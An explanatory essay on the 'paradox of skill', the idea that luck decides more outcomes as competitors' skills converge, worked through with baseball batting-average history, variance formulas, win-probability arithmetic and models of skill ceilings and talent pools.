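# The paradox of skill: why luck decides more as competitors approach a skill ceiling

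## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

The paradox of skill is the observation that luck plays a larger part in deciding who wins as competitors become better and more alike. Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, described it in his book *The Success Equation* (2012). In an early-2013 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, he said that where skill and luck both count, "as skill improves, luck becomes more important in determining outcomes." This happens because a player's advantage comes from being better than the opponent, and practice on both sides can shrink the gap between them to almost nothing while the amount of luck stays the same. The result seems paradoxical because people usually expect more skill to leave less room for luck.

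In tennis, luck is more likely to decide a match when the players are close in skill. MoneySense's *Is beating the market harder than ever?*, which draws on a conversation with the investment writer Larry Swedroe, uses Novak Djokovic as an example. Djokovic beats the 200th best player in the world almost every time, but a match against the second or third best often comes down to a shot that lands just inside the line. The writer adds that luck is no factor at all against the weaker player, which is imprecise. Lucky shots happen in that match too, probably about as often, but their effect is too small to close the gap in skill.

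### From .400 hitters to fund managers

The idea began as a question about baseball. A batting average is the fraction of a hitter's official attempts that end in a hit, and a season average of .400, or four hits in ten, is exceptional. Between 1901 and 1930, at least one player reached .400 in nine seasons. Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941, but by 1983 no one in either major league had reached .400 again. That year, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took up the question of why in *Losing the Edge*, published in *Vanity Fair*.

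Gould rejected the idea that the old hitters were simply greater men. He accepted that the usual explanations, such as relief pitchers, night games and tiring schedules, had important effects, although Mauboussin, retelling the story, says he dismissed them outright. His own explanation was that a league-leading average is the extreme of a whole population of averages, and it can fall because the averages have moved closer together, even if the best players are no worse. Gould compared baseball to the early echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins, which came in more than twenty basic forms, of which five survive. Baseball, he thought, had likewise tried many ways of playing and then settled on the good ones. When he checked the record books, he found that both the best and the worst regular hitters had moved toward the league average over the decades. He was ready to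 bet that Rod Carew, a star of the 1970s who never hit .400, could match Willie Keeler, who hit .432 in 1897.

Gould's argument does not involve luck. He comes closest to discussing it when he cautions that seasons were short in the 1870s, so players had fewer times at bat and their averages must scatter more widely, just as averages do in June compared with the end of a season. He treats that scatter as a nuisance in the data. In later work he added a limit, the "right wall" of the best possible play. As players improve and their bell curve moves toward the wall, he wrote in a passage that the CFA Institute (2020) quotes, "variation must shrink at the right tail."

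Bernstein (1998) applied the comparison to finance before Mauboussin's book. *Where, Oh Where Are the .400 Hitters of Yesteryear?* suggested that the super investment manager was disappearing too, probably because stock markets had become more efficient. In a passage that Langis quotes, Bernstein compares the educated, well-informed investors who stand in a would-be star's way to the better defending teams that a batter faces.

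Mauboussin told Knowledge at Wharton that the idea was not his and that he had learned it from Gould. That is generous, since Gould's essay lacks the half about luck. Mauboussin added it with a simple model in a short 2012 essay, which Morreale (2014) reprinted in *An Informational Report of Active Investment Management* for a Californian city's financial commission. In the model, a player draws one numbered card from a skill jar and one from a luck jar, and their sum is the season's result. A great hitter may draw a low luck card and finish below his true level, while a .406 season takes a very high card from each jar. Over the decades, the numbers in the skill jar move closer together while those in the luck jar stay the same, so the luck card does more to decide who finishes above whom.

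Gould measured batting averages, and in Mauboussin's model each batting average is the sum of a card from the skill jar and a card from the luck jar. Attributing all of the shrinkage to the skill jar therefore assumes that the luck jar did not change. That may be a fair assumption for baseball, but anyone who applies the model to another field has to make it again.

### What counts as luck

Mauboussin holds that luck exists when something happens to a person or group, it can be good or bad, and it is reasonable to expect that the outcome could have been different. He repeated these conditions in Morningstar Advisor (2013), and he regards the third as essential. He also defines luck more briefly as what lies outside one's control. By that definition, people do not make their own luck. Hard work and persistence are within a person's control, so Mauboussin counts them as skill.

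FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill*, a reader's notes on the book, also distinguishes randomness, which belongs to a whole system, from luck, which belongs to an individual in it. If a thousand people each toss ten coins, randomness makes it more likely than not that somebody gets ten heads, and which person gets them is a matter of luck. The notes describe luck as a residual, meaning what remains of an outcome after subtracting skill.

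The residual and the test of control do not always give the same answer. Height is outside a basketball player's control, yet it helps in every game. A golfer could perhaps have prevented a lapse of attention on one putt, yet the lapse does little to predict the next putt. For measurement, it is more useful to ask whether an advantage recurs. Skill is therefore the stable part of a competitor's performance, which carries over from one trial to the next, whatever its source. Luck is the part of a result that does not carry over and could reasonably have been different with the same skill. The basketball player's height therefore counts as skill, and the golfer's lapse counts as luck.

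Mauboussin takes much the same approach to data. He checks whether a statistic persists, meaning whether players' figures in one season correlate with their figures in the next, and he treats high persistence as a sign of skill and low persistence as a sign of luck. On-base percentage, which also credits a batter for reaching base without a hit, persists better than batting average, so he considers it the better measure of skill.

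Mauboussin's interviewer, the Wharton professor Adam Grant, pointed out a weakness in the test. A batter who comes up next to a very good hitter may get on base more often because of that hitter. This help persists as long as the batting order does, so the test wrongly credits the batter with it. Mauboussin agreed that separating the batter's skill from such help was "super difficult" and said that he had worked with whole teams partly for that reason. The problem is worse in business, because a firm's brand, staff and location all persist together and it is hard to tell which of them produced the profit.

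### Spread, variance and the ceiling

Saying that competitors have become more alike requires a measure of how much they differ. Suppose that five players have skills worth 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 points. Their average is 10, and they differ from it by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. These differences always average zero, because the pluses cancel the minuses. Statisticians therefore square them, which gives 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9. The average of the squares, 4, is the variance. Its square root, 2, is the standard deviation, which is in points again and shows roughly how far a typical player is from the average. If skills follow a bell curve, about two thirds of players fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95 per cent within two.

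Now let everyone train. Two quite different things can happen.

| League | Skills of the five players | Average | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| After training that helps all equally | 17, 19, 20, 21, 23 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| After training that helps the weak most | 18.5, 19.5, 20, 20.5, 21.5 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Training doubles the average skill in both cases, but the players' skill levels move closer together only in the case where training helps the weaker players most. The paradox of skill applies only in that case. The spread of skill, which is separate from the average, is the standard deviation of skill among those who compete with one another. It excludes anyone who never gets into the league.

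Mauboussin's line about skill improving is therefore shorthand, and one of his own examples shows how it can mislead. He borrows a case from the business professor Phil Rosenzweig, about a large American retailer that set out to improve its inventory turnover, the number of times a year it sells through its stock. Its turnover rose from 3.4 in 1994 to 4.6 in 2002, while its main competitor's rose from 5.1 to 8.1. Mauboussin rightly concludes that getting better is no use if a rival gets better faster. Both firms improved, but the gap between them grew from 1.7 turns to 3.5. If turnover measures their skill and the luck in retailing stayed the same, skill separated them more clearly in 2002 than in 1994, which is the reverse of the paradox.

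The share of luck is the variance in results due to luck divided by the total variance in results. It uses variances because the variances of two independent sources add up, unlike their standard deviations.

A skill ceiling is the best performance that any competitor, however able, could reach at a task. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, because a careful child can learn never to lose, and even a genius can then do no better than draw against that child. Gould's right wall differs slightly from a skill ceiling because it marks the limit of human players. Mauboussin describes the same kind of limit when he remarks that a man can run only so fast, since a motorcycle can go faster. The task sets the skill ceiling, and human players may reach the limits of their own bodies and brains long before they get near it.

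### Three statements that sound alike

The subtitle of Mauboussin's essay, *Why Greater Skill Leads to More Luck*, is not meant literally. He does not believe that luck itself grows, for example through stronger winds or stranger bounces, and his model rules this out because the luck jar never changes.

He claims that luck makes up a larger share of the differences between results. Morningstar's *Luck and Skill*, a report of a talk he gave, states this more carefully, saying that luck becomes more important in the "outcome variance". In the small league above, the best player leads the runner-up by 2 points before training and by 1 point after the training that helps the weak most. A lucky break worth 1.5 points would not be enough to win the runner-up the title before training, but it would be afterwards.

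Skill still matters even when luck decides more of the results. A beginner with a skill of 5 will lose to everybody in the league that averages 20, even with lucky breaks. In a newspaper interview quoted in Farnam Street's *The Paradox of Skill*, Mauboussin says that luck matters a lot in investing because skill is "very high and consistent", but that skill has a much better chance of showing over longer periods. Kling's *Michael Mauboussin on Luck* also reports his view that nobody gets to compete without a high level of skill. Mauboussin's favourite illustration is the hitting streak in baseball. Joe DiMaggio once hit safely in 56 consecutive games, which surely took luck. Yet the major league players who have had streaks of 30 games or more have a career average above .300, well above the norm. Long streaks therefore go to skilled players, though many skilled players never have one.

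The distinction matters when companies set a new chief executive's pay and when investors choose a fund. Fortune (2013) reports Mauboussin's complaint that both groups often ignore luck entirely and treat past success as proof of skill. If luck's share of the differences has grown, that mistake has become more expensive. But it would be a worse mistake to conclude that anybody could run the company.

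The question also arises for artificial intelligence, because several developers are building systems for the same kinds of work, and those systems might approach a common limit. Anyone who is slightly ahead, or worried about a rival who is, will want to know whether the better system would win nearly every time or only a little more than half the time. Human competitors become similar in skill partly because their bodies have similar limits on speed, memory and attention. Computer systems do not share those limits, so a ceiling could make them similar in skill only if the task itself had one and the systems were close to it.

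## The arithmetic: how a narrower spread of skill raises the share of luck

In Mauboussin's two-jar model, result = skill + luck. The luck cards average zero, because a steady bonus would recur in every trial and so count as skill. The model also assumes that skill and luck are independent, so good players are no more likely than bad ones to draw a good luck card.

When skill and luck are independent, their variances add. Suppose that half the players are 2 points above the average in skill and half are 2 points below it, which gives a variance of 4. Luck then adds or removes 1 point with equal chance, which gives a variance of 1. The four equally likely results are 3, 1, −1 and −3 points from the average. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, the sum of 4 and 1. The standard deviations of 2 and 1 do not add in this way, since the results have a standard deviation of about 2.2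 rather than 3.

Write σS for the spread of skill and σL for the standard deviation of luck. Then:

variance of results = σS² + σL²

share of luck = σL² / (σS² + σL²)

The share depends only on the ratio of σS to σL. Changing the units of the score, say from metres to feet, multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the share unchanged.

### Why the average level drops out

The formula does not include the average level of skill. Training that helps everyone equally leaves σS unchanged, as in the small league of five players. Given the same luck, each match also has the same winner, because the more skilled player wins when their lead in skill is larger than any deficit in luck, and the training does not change that lead.

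A contest can therefore demand great skill and still involve a lot of luck. In a passage reposted in *Skill-Luck Continuum*, Mauboussin notes that throwing a fast pitch and hitting one both take enormous skill, but pitchers and hitters have improved roughly in step, so their gains offset each other. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, compare poker with bezique, an old card game that few people now study. The best poker players are far more skilled at their game than the best bezique players are at theirs, yet both may win about the same proportion of their games.

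The level of skill therefore matters only if it changes the spread, which can also change with the choice of competitors. Gilbert and Wells conclude that the amount of luck in a game depends on the population that plays it, so a game could involve more luck among professionals than among amateurs. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017) applied this idea to sports leagues by looking for the teams whose removal would leave a completely random tournament. *Estimation of Skill Distributions* (2020) instead measures the spread by how far the distribution of skill is from uniform, and likewise concludes that a game is essentially one of chance when skill levels cluster around one point.

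### A worked example

Now hold luck at σL = 5 and halve the spread of skill twice.

| Spread of skill (σS) | Variance of skill | Variance of luck | Variance of results | Share of luck | Chance that the better of two competitors wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% | 85% |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 25 | 31.25 | 80% | 65% |

Each halving of the spread of skill cuts its variance to a quarter. Luck's share therefore rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although the amount of luck is the same in every row. The standard deviation of the results falls from about 11 points to under 6, so someone who saw only the final standings might wrongly conclude that the contest involved less luck.

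The last column comes from a second formula, which applies when skill and luck both follow bell curves:

chance that the better competitor wins = 1/2 + arctan(σS/σL)/π

Here two competitors picked at random meet once, each draws a luck card, and the higher total of skill and luck wins. Every possible match can be plotted as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the better player's lead in skill, and the vertical axis shows that player's lead in luck, which is negative when the opponent is luckier. If each lead is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the points scatter evenly in all directions across the right half of the graph, a fan of 180 degrees. The left half is empty because the better player's lead in skill is always positive.

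The better player wins everywhere in the upper 90 degrees of the fan, where luck helps too. The better player also wins below the horizontal, down to an angle of arctan(σS/σL), where bad luck cancels the lead in skill. When σS and σL are equal, that angle is 45 degrees, so the better player wins in 135 of the 180 degrees, or 75 per cent of matches.

Psychologists use an equivalent formula to explain correlations to people without statistical training. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, trace it to a 1994 paper by William Dunlap, who asked how often two randomly chosen people keep the same order on two measures. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives the formula as arcsin(r)/π + 0.5, where r is the correlation. The two formulas give the same answer when the measures are skill and result, because r² is then skill's share of the variance. Dunlap's example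 was the correlation of 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63 per cent chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. A single match in the league with 80 per cent luck has a correlation of 0.45 between skill and result, so it is only slightly more reliable for ranking two players by skill than fathers' heights are for ranking two sons by height.

### Why "80 per cent luck" still leaves a favourite

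The figure of 80 per cent luck is a share of squared distances, so it does not mean that chance settles four matches in five. Squaring exaggerates the larger source: in the last row of the table, luck is typically twice as large as skill, which makes its variance four times as large.

Luck must also favour the weaker player to change the winner. In half of all matches it favours the better player, who wins. In the other half it favours the weaker player, but about 30 per cent of the time by too little to close the gap. The better player therefore wins about 65 per cent of all matches (50 per cent plus 30 per cent of the other 50), odds of nearly two to one.

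That 65 per cent is an average over all possible pairs, and the odds vary widely between them. In the same league, a player who is 5 points better than the opponent wins about 76 per cent of the time, while one who is 1 point better wins about 56 per cent. Competitors this close are near-peer rivals, meaning that their difference in skill is small compared with the noise in a single contest. The formula also covers only two competitors. In a field of fifty, the best competitor is less likely to finish first, because they have to beat whichever of the other forty-nine has the best combination of skill and luck that day.

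### The limit on any forecast

The share of luck also limits how well anyone can predict results. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) uses a slightly more general model, s = f(q) + ε, where s is success, q is skill, and ε is luck, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with skill. The function f gives the expected success for each level of skill. It need not be a straight line; for example, a small advantage in skill could bring a large advantage in sales.

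They define F as the fraction of the variance in success that remains among competitors of identical skill. In a world of pure skill F is close to 0, because equally skilled people do equally well. In a world of pure luck it is close to 1, because people of the same skill differ as much as everyone else does. The usual score for a forecast is R², the fraction of the variance in outcomes that it explains. A forecaster who knew everyone's skill and also knew f would make errors only because of luck, so:

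F = 1 − R²

In the additive model, F is the share of luck, so even a perfect judge of skill could explain at most 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the variance in the table's three leagues. In the third league, the judge's best way to pick winners would be to choose the stronger player each time, which would be right in 65 per cent of matches.

Real forecasters do worse, since they don't know the true f and have to estimate skill from what they can observe. The variance they leave unexplained is therefore only an upper limit on luck. Martin and colleagues' best model explained less than half of the variance in how widely posts spread on Twitter, and they accepted that better data might explain some of the rest. They also restrict the limit to forecasts made beforehand, because a forecaster who watches the first half of a match has already seen some of the luck.

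### Estimating a spread that nobody can see

Researchers can't observe skill directly, but they can often calculate how much results would vary by chance alone. Subtracting this chance variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance of skill. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a version of this method by the baseball statistics analysts Tom Tango and Phil Birnbaum.

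They began with the fraction of games that each major league team won in a season, which had a standard deviation of 0.070, or about 11 wins in 162 games. They then treated each game as a fair coin toss. For g games, the standard deviation of the fraction won is the square root of 0.25/g, which is about 0.039 for 162 games, or roughly 6 wins. If luck is independent of talent, the variance of talent is 0.070² − 0.039², and its standard deviation is about 0.058. Luck's share of the variance is 0.039²/0.070², or about 31 per cent. By the formula above, the better of two randomly chosen teams would finish with the better record about 81 per cent of the time. Over a season of only 74 games, luck and talent would contribute equally to the variance.

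We can use the same share to decide how far to discount a good record. A team with 100 wins and 62 losses has won 19 more games than a team with an even record. About 31 per cent of that lead is probably luck, so the best guess at the team's true level is about 94 wins, 13 above even. This fall back towards the average is called reversion to the mean. Martin and colleagues point out that Mauboussin's account of skill and luck centres on it.

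Treating each game as a fair coin toss is a simplification, since good teams win more than half their games, but the error is small. The variance for a team that wins 60 per cent of its games is still 96 per cent of the variance for a fair coin. An unbalanced fixture list can cause a larger error. Mauboussin divides the variance expected from chance by the variance in teams' observed win rates. Gilbert and Wells object that a team may have a poor win rate because it happened to face strong opponents. Differences in scheduling are then counted as differences in skill, so the method works properly only when the fixtures are balanced.

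A reader of the Columbia post raised a more basic objection. He argued that the force and angle of the throw determine even a coin toss, so "luck" is only a name for whatever the model leaves out. A defender of the method replied that this is a fair criticism of analysts who subtract everything they can explain and call the rest luck, because the rest includes every factor they forgot to measure. Tango and Birnbaum instead start from a theory of how much variation chance alone would produce. This is a good answer where such a theory exists, as it does for wins and losses. No such theory is obvious for a company's annual profit, so analysts have to rely on persistence or on forecasts, and both can mislead.

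### When skill and luck are not independent

If luck tends to favour the skilled, the variance of results gains a third term and becomes σS² + σL² + 2ρσSσL, where ρ is the correlation between skill and luck. If σS and σL both equal 5, as in the example where luck's share was 50 per cent, and ρ is 0.5, the variance is 75, and 25 of that comes from the correlation.

By the definition of luck, those 25 points count as skill, because any part of a lucky break that follows from skill will recur. In this example each point of skill brings, on average, half a point of good fortune, so skill is worth one and a half times as much. The variance due to skill rises to 56.25, and the unpredictable part of luck has a variance of 18.75. Luck's share falls to 25 per cent, and the better player wins 83 per cent of the time.

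A correlation of −0.5 has the opposite effect. A league creates such a correlation when it gives its strongest teams the hardest fixtures, and here the tougher games take away half of each extra point of skill. The variance due to skill shrinks to 6.25, luck's share rises to 75 per cent, and the better player wins 67 per cent of the time. The subtraction method would fail badly in this case, because the total variance is 25, and an analyst who subtracted the original 25 for luck would conclude that the competitors did not differ in skill.

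The paradox also requires noise to shrink more slowly than the spread of skill. If practice halves both, luck's share stays the same. Noise can even grow with quality. In a simulation by Martin and colleagues, success was less predictable when products varied more in quality, probably because the best products had the most variable outcomes.

A single number may be too simple a measure of skill. Gilbert and Wells note that in some games player A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No set of skill scores can reproduce this stable pattern, so the additive model would count part of it as luck.

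### Abelson's batting paradox

Even when the arithmetic is right, the share of luck can give a poor idea of how much skill matters. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, the psychologist Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variance in getting a hit in a single official time at bat came from differences in skill between major league baseball players.

Abelson assumed that players' true batting averages had a mean of .270 and a standard deviation of .025, so the variance of skill was .025², or 0.000625. Counting a hit as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance in a single attempt by an average batter is .270 × .730, or about 0.197. Skill therefore explains about one third of 1 per cent of the variance in a single attempt, and luck accounts for nearly all the rest. Abelson found this hard to believe, so he asked people in Yale's psychology department who understood both baseball and variance to estimate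 the figure. The median of their 61 estimates was 25 per cent, about 75 times too high.

A very good batter who hits .320 gets 100 more hits in every thousand attempts than a poor one who hits .220, yet skill explains only 1.3 per cent of the variance in whether they get a hit. James Hanley of McGill University, in an unpublished 1986 reply to Abelson, attributed the small figure to the all-or-nothing outcome. Each attempt produces one hit or none, so every result lies far from the pair's average of 0.27. Hanley also calculated that if each batter has one attempt, both get a hit or both fail about 60 per cent of the time. When only one gets a hit, it is the better batter about five times in eight, which is a real advantage even though skill explains so little of the variance.

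Small advantages also accumulate. Hanley calculated that over 400 attempts, less than a full season for a regular player, skill explains about 55 per cent of the variance in batting averages. Abelson added that a team scores by getting several hits close together, so a side full of good batters gains more than their separate averages suggest. The share of luck therefore depends on the unit measured, such as one attempt, one match or one season, and omitting the unit can make skill seem trivial or decisive.

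Psychologists disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, consider squaring a correlation misleading. They argue that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining single events but may have real consequences before long. Abelson's figure for batting corresponds to a correlation of about that size, 0.056. *Not all effects are indispensable* replies that a single mechanism is very unlikely to operate alone in everyday life, so other influences may change a small effect as it accumulates. Baseball largely avoids this difficulty because a batter repeats much the same task hundreds of times and the hits are easy to count. In a field where rivals copy a successful method or change their own in response, a small advantage may disappear before it adds up.

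## Why the spread of skill narrows near a ceiling, and when it does not

Luck's share rises only if the spread of skill narrows, and baseball's long record lets us check whether it does. Before measuring the spread, Gould ruled out a simpler explanation for the disappearance of .400 hitters, that the best averages had fallen along with everyone else's. He compared two decades in which the American League's overall batting average was almost the same, .259 in 1911–20 and .257 in 1951–60. Three seasons in the earlier decade had a hitter above .400, and in 1912 an average of .348 ranked only fifth. In the later decade, only three league leaders beat .348.

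If the whole range of averages had contracted, the worst hitters should also have moved towards the middle. The *Baseball Encyclopedia* listed each season's five highest averages but not the lowest, so Gould searched the rosters for the five lowest among players with at least 300 at bats. For each league and year, he measured how far the top five and bottom five were from the league average, then averaged those distances by decade.

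A point of batting average is one thousandth, so .300 is ten points above .290. In the nineteenth century, the five best hitters stood 91 points above the league average. The gap was 81 points from 1901 to 1930 and 69 points over the next five decades. It fell in steps, with decade figures ranging only from 80 to 83 in the middle period and from 67 to 70 in the last. The gap between the league average and the worst hitters also shrank, from 71 to 54 points during the nineteenth century, then to the mid-40s early in the twentieth and to the mid-30s later.

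The 1970s were an exception, because the lower gap widened back into the 40s. Each league had grown from eight teams to ten in the early 1960s and to twelve in 1969, which gave regular places to weaker players. Gould had expected this to widen the upper gap too, since weak newcomers lower the league average from which he measured the stars, and he was surprised that it did not. A larger league also has more regulars, so its top five are a more select group and should stand out slightly more. Since the upper gap did not widen despite both effects, something else was probably still narrowing it.

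Gould later replaced the groups of five with the standard deviation of all regular players' averages, in a 1986 article for *Discover* magazine and in his book *Full House* (1996). According to a summary of the *Discover* article by the International Jugglers' Association (1988), the average had no long-run trend, while the deviation around it kept falling. Dan Fox of Baseball Prospectus extended the graph to 2006, dividing each season's standard deviation by its mean so that high-hitting seasons would not look more varied just because their averages were higher. The spread shrank quickly in the early years and more slowly after about 1940. In the 1920s an average of .400 was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for regular players, and by the 1990s it was 3.98 above. If averages follow a bell curve, a regular player's chance of a .400 season fell from about one in 290 to about one in 29,000.

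### Whether luck's share rose

These spreads still reflect both skill and luck. We can separate the two for 1911 and 1997 using figures from *Primer for Full House Modeling* (Eck, 2025), which cover players with at least 320 at bats in each season. If a typical hitter has a chance p of a hit in each of n at bats, luck alone gives his average a variance of p(1 − p)/n. In the table, we subtract this variance from the observed one, assuming 450 at bats per player in both seasons.

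| Season | Mean average | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation of luck | Spread of skill | Share of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | .2835 | .0391 | .0212 | .0328 | 30% |
| 1997 | .2769 | .0287 | .0211 | .0194 | 54% |

Luck barely changed, as Mauboussin's model requires. The observed spread fell by about a quarter, but the spread of skill fell by about two fifths. The more skilled of two randomly chosen regular hitters would have finished with the higher average about 82 per cent of the time in 1911 and about 74 per cent in 1997.

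The assumed number of at bats changes luck's share in each season, but the share rises from 1911 to 1997 either way. With 400 at bats it rises from 33 to 61 per cent, and with 500 from 27 to 49 per cent. Even if the 1911 players had only 400 and the 1997 players had 500, it would have risen from 33 to 49 per cent. The bigger weakness is that these are only two seasons, which Eck picked to compare two famous hitters. Another pair would give somewhat different numbers.

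The statistician Jim Albert used a fuller model to estimate hitters' true abilities. In *Batting Average*, Albert (2023) reports that 14 players hit above .300 in 2018, but he estimated that only three had a true chance above .300 of getting a hit in each at bat. When he redrew Gould's graph, however, the standard deviation of batting averages was flat in recent seasons. The spread of on-base percentage, which Mauboussin considers a better measure of skill, was low in the 1980s, higher around 2000 and then low again. Fox had found that the spread of batting averages was still falling over the three decades to 2006, but he included anyone with one at bat per scheduled game, whereas Albert required three. The early narrowing is therefore well established, but the later trend depends on which statistic is used and which players count as regulars.

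### Whether batting average measures skill

Nelson (2020), in *The Success Equation Book Review*, rejects the paradox for baseball, as he does for mutual funds. He argues that hitters now accept a lower batting average in exchange for more home runs, so batting average no longer measures what they are trying to do. He also thinks luck plays a large part when a ball drops between two fielders but very little in a home run. Albert partly supports him. He randomly split the batted balls of 2017 into two halves and found that a player's average in one half was the worst of three predictors of his average in the other.

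But home runs do not explain the narrowing well. Home-run hitting took off with Babe Ruth around 1920, but Gould's upper gap had already fallen from 91 points to about 81 by then, and it hardly changed during the 1920s. A general switch to power hitting would also more likely lower everyone's average than bring the best and the worst closer together. It could narrow the range only if the best hitters for average lost more points than the others, and Nelson offers no evidence that they did.

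Nelson's sounder point is that a narrow spread can also come from a shared lack of skill. If no child on a Little League team is strong enough to hit a home run, every child's home-run total is zero. A claim that players converged because they improved therefore needs separate evidence that they improved.

Fox found evidence in pitchers' hitting that other hitters have improved. Teams choose pitchers for their pitching, so their hitting should stay roughly constant and can serve as a yardstick for everyone else's. Compared with other players, pitchers have hit worse and worse since 1871, although the decline slowed to less than half its earlier rate after about 1946. They did relatively better during the Second World War, when minor leaguers replaced major leaguers in the services. But pitchers may also have practised batting less as their job became more specialised, which would exaggerate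 the trend.

Evidence from baseball's Triple Crown is mixed. A batter wins it by leading his league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Someone always leads each category, but as players become more alike, one player is less likely to lead all three. According to Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns*, nine batters did it in the 34 seasons before 1967 and only one has done it since. Seven pitchers won the pitching Triple Crown in the same 34 seasons, and ten have won it since 1967. Andres suggests that good teammates help a pitcher in two of his three categories, so the feat demands less of the pitcher himself. That may be right, but the pitching record then does little to support the theory.

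### Closing in on a ceiling

In *Full House*, Gould argued that players who compete under the same rules for long enough settle on the best methods. After that, he wrote, an elite hitter "lacks the space for taking advantage of the suboptimality in others" (quoted in Fox).

A ceiling can bring competitors together. Suppose one player is 40 points below the best possible performance, another is 20 points below it, and each closes 20 per cent of the remaining distance in every period.

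| Period | Weaker player's distance | Stronger player's distance | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Both distances shrink to 0.8 times their size each period, so the gap does too. After five periods the gap is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of its original size. If a whole league improves this way, its spread of skill shrinks by the same factor and the variance falls to about 11 per cent. In a league where skill and luck began with equal variances, luck's share of the variance in results would rise from 50 to 90 per cent, and the more skilled of two randomly chosen players would win 60 per cent of the time instead of 75.

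The spread narrows in this way only if every player closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling. In the first period, the weaker player gains 8 points and the stronger only 4. That difference is plausible if the weaker player has more obvious faults to correct and a better player to copy, but not if the stronger player also learns faster. Suppose two players start 40 and 38 points from the ceiling, and the better one closes 30 per cent of the remaining distance each period while the other closes only 10 per cent. The gap between them grows from 2 points to about 17 over five periods before it begins to shrink. Two players who keep closing in on a fixed ceiling will eventually be close together, but the gap between them may widen for a long time first.

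In baseball, the evidence for such a ceiling is indirect. Batting averages cannot show hitters approaching one, because pitchers and fielders also improve. Fielding percentage, the share of chances that a fielder handles without an error, is closer to an absolute measure and cannot exceed 1.000. Fox reports that it rose, particularly from 1870 to the 1960s. He also notes that gains in sprint records shrink as runners near the limits of the human body. The model predicts this slowdown, though a shortage of new training methods could also cause it.

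### Keeping weak players out

The spread of skill can also narrow without any player getting better. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball and the Paradoxical Disappearance of the .400 Hitter* (Miceli, 2005) compares baseball to licensed professions, where a minimum standard raises average quality by excluding the worst practitioners. Better scouting, the minor leagues and college baseball have had the same effect on the major leagues. In Miceli's model, the best player's ability stays fixed while the minimum ability rises, and a hitter's average depends on his ability divided by the league's average ability.

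Suppose that abilities are spread evenly from 60 to 100, so the average is 80 and the best player is 25 per cent above it. If teams stop hiring anyone below 80, the average rises to 90 and the same player is only 11 per cent above it. Suppose also that a player's batting average is proportional to his ability divided by the league's average ability, and that rule-makers hold the league batting average at .260, as they have roughly done by adjusting the strike zone and the height of the pitcher's mound. The best hitter's batting average then falls from .325 to .289, although his ability hasn't changed. The worst regular's rises from .195 to .231, so the gap between best and worst shrinks from .130 to .058.

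Selection into tiers has a similar effect outside baseball. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, a theoretical economics paper, notes that luck plays an especially large role in contests among people already sorted into groups of roughly equal ability. For example, a promotion contest among senior managers excludes everyone who did not reach that level.

Expansion brings weaker players back in, which fits the lower gap in the 1970s. But Miceli's model also predicts that the best hitters should have pulled further ahead of the average, and Gould found that they did not. A growing supply of talent might have offset the expansion, as Fox believes, but a supply large enough to offset it completely should also have kept the weakest regulars from slipping. Exclusion probably explains part of the narrowing, and players' improvement some of the rest.

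### Drawing on more people

Eck uses estimates that baseball's pool of potential players grew from about 1.7 million in 1911 to 9.7 million in 1997. Whether the best players in a larger pool are closer together in skill depends on how quickly talent thins out at the top.

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, worked out the mathematics for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much a firm can charge when buyers prefer its product to the next best one, and found that this depends on the expected gap between the highest and the second-highest of n random draws. For a bell curve or an exponential curve, the gap is approximately:

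expected gap ≈ 1 / (n × f(x))

Here x is the level of skill that one person in n exceeds, and f(x) is the height of the distribution curve at that level. Multiplying f(x) by n gives the number of people per point of skill near the top. With five people per point, neighbours in the ranking are typically a fifth of a point apart.

Adding people makes the top more crowded, but it also moves the best person further above the average, where talent is scarcer. The gap between the top competitors shrinks only if the crowding effect is stronger.

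| How talent thins out at the top | Expected gap between the best two if the pool grows from 1 million to 10 million |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread up to a hard limit | Falls to about a tenth |
| Normal (bell curve) | Falls by about 7% |
| Exponential | Stays the same |
| Power law with exponent 2 | Grows about 3.2 times |

In an exponential distribution, raising the skill cutoff by one point always removes the same fraction of the people still above it, so the typical gap between the best and second-best person stays about the same however high the best score is. In a power law with exponent 2, doubling the cutoff removes only three quarters of the people above it. *Theory of Financial Risk*, a work on probability in markets, gives a typical ratio of about 2^(1/μ) between the largest and second-largest values in a power law with exponent μ. With an exponent of 2, the leader is therefore typically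 about 41 per cent ahead of the runner-up in a pool of any size, and the gap in points grows with the pool because both scores rise.

A hard limit does little to narrow the gap between the best two competitors when very few people come near it. Gabaix and colleagues include a distribution of this kind, in which the gap shrinks only with the square of the logarithm of n.

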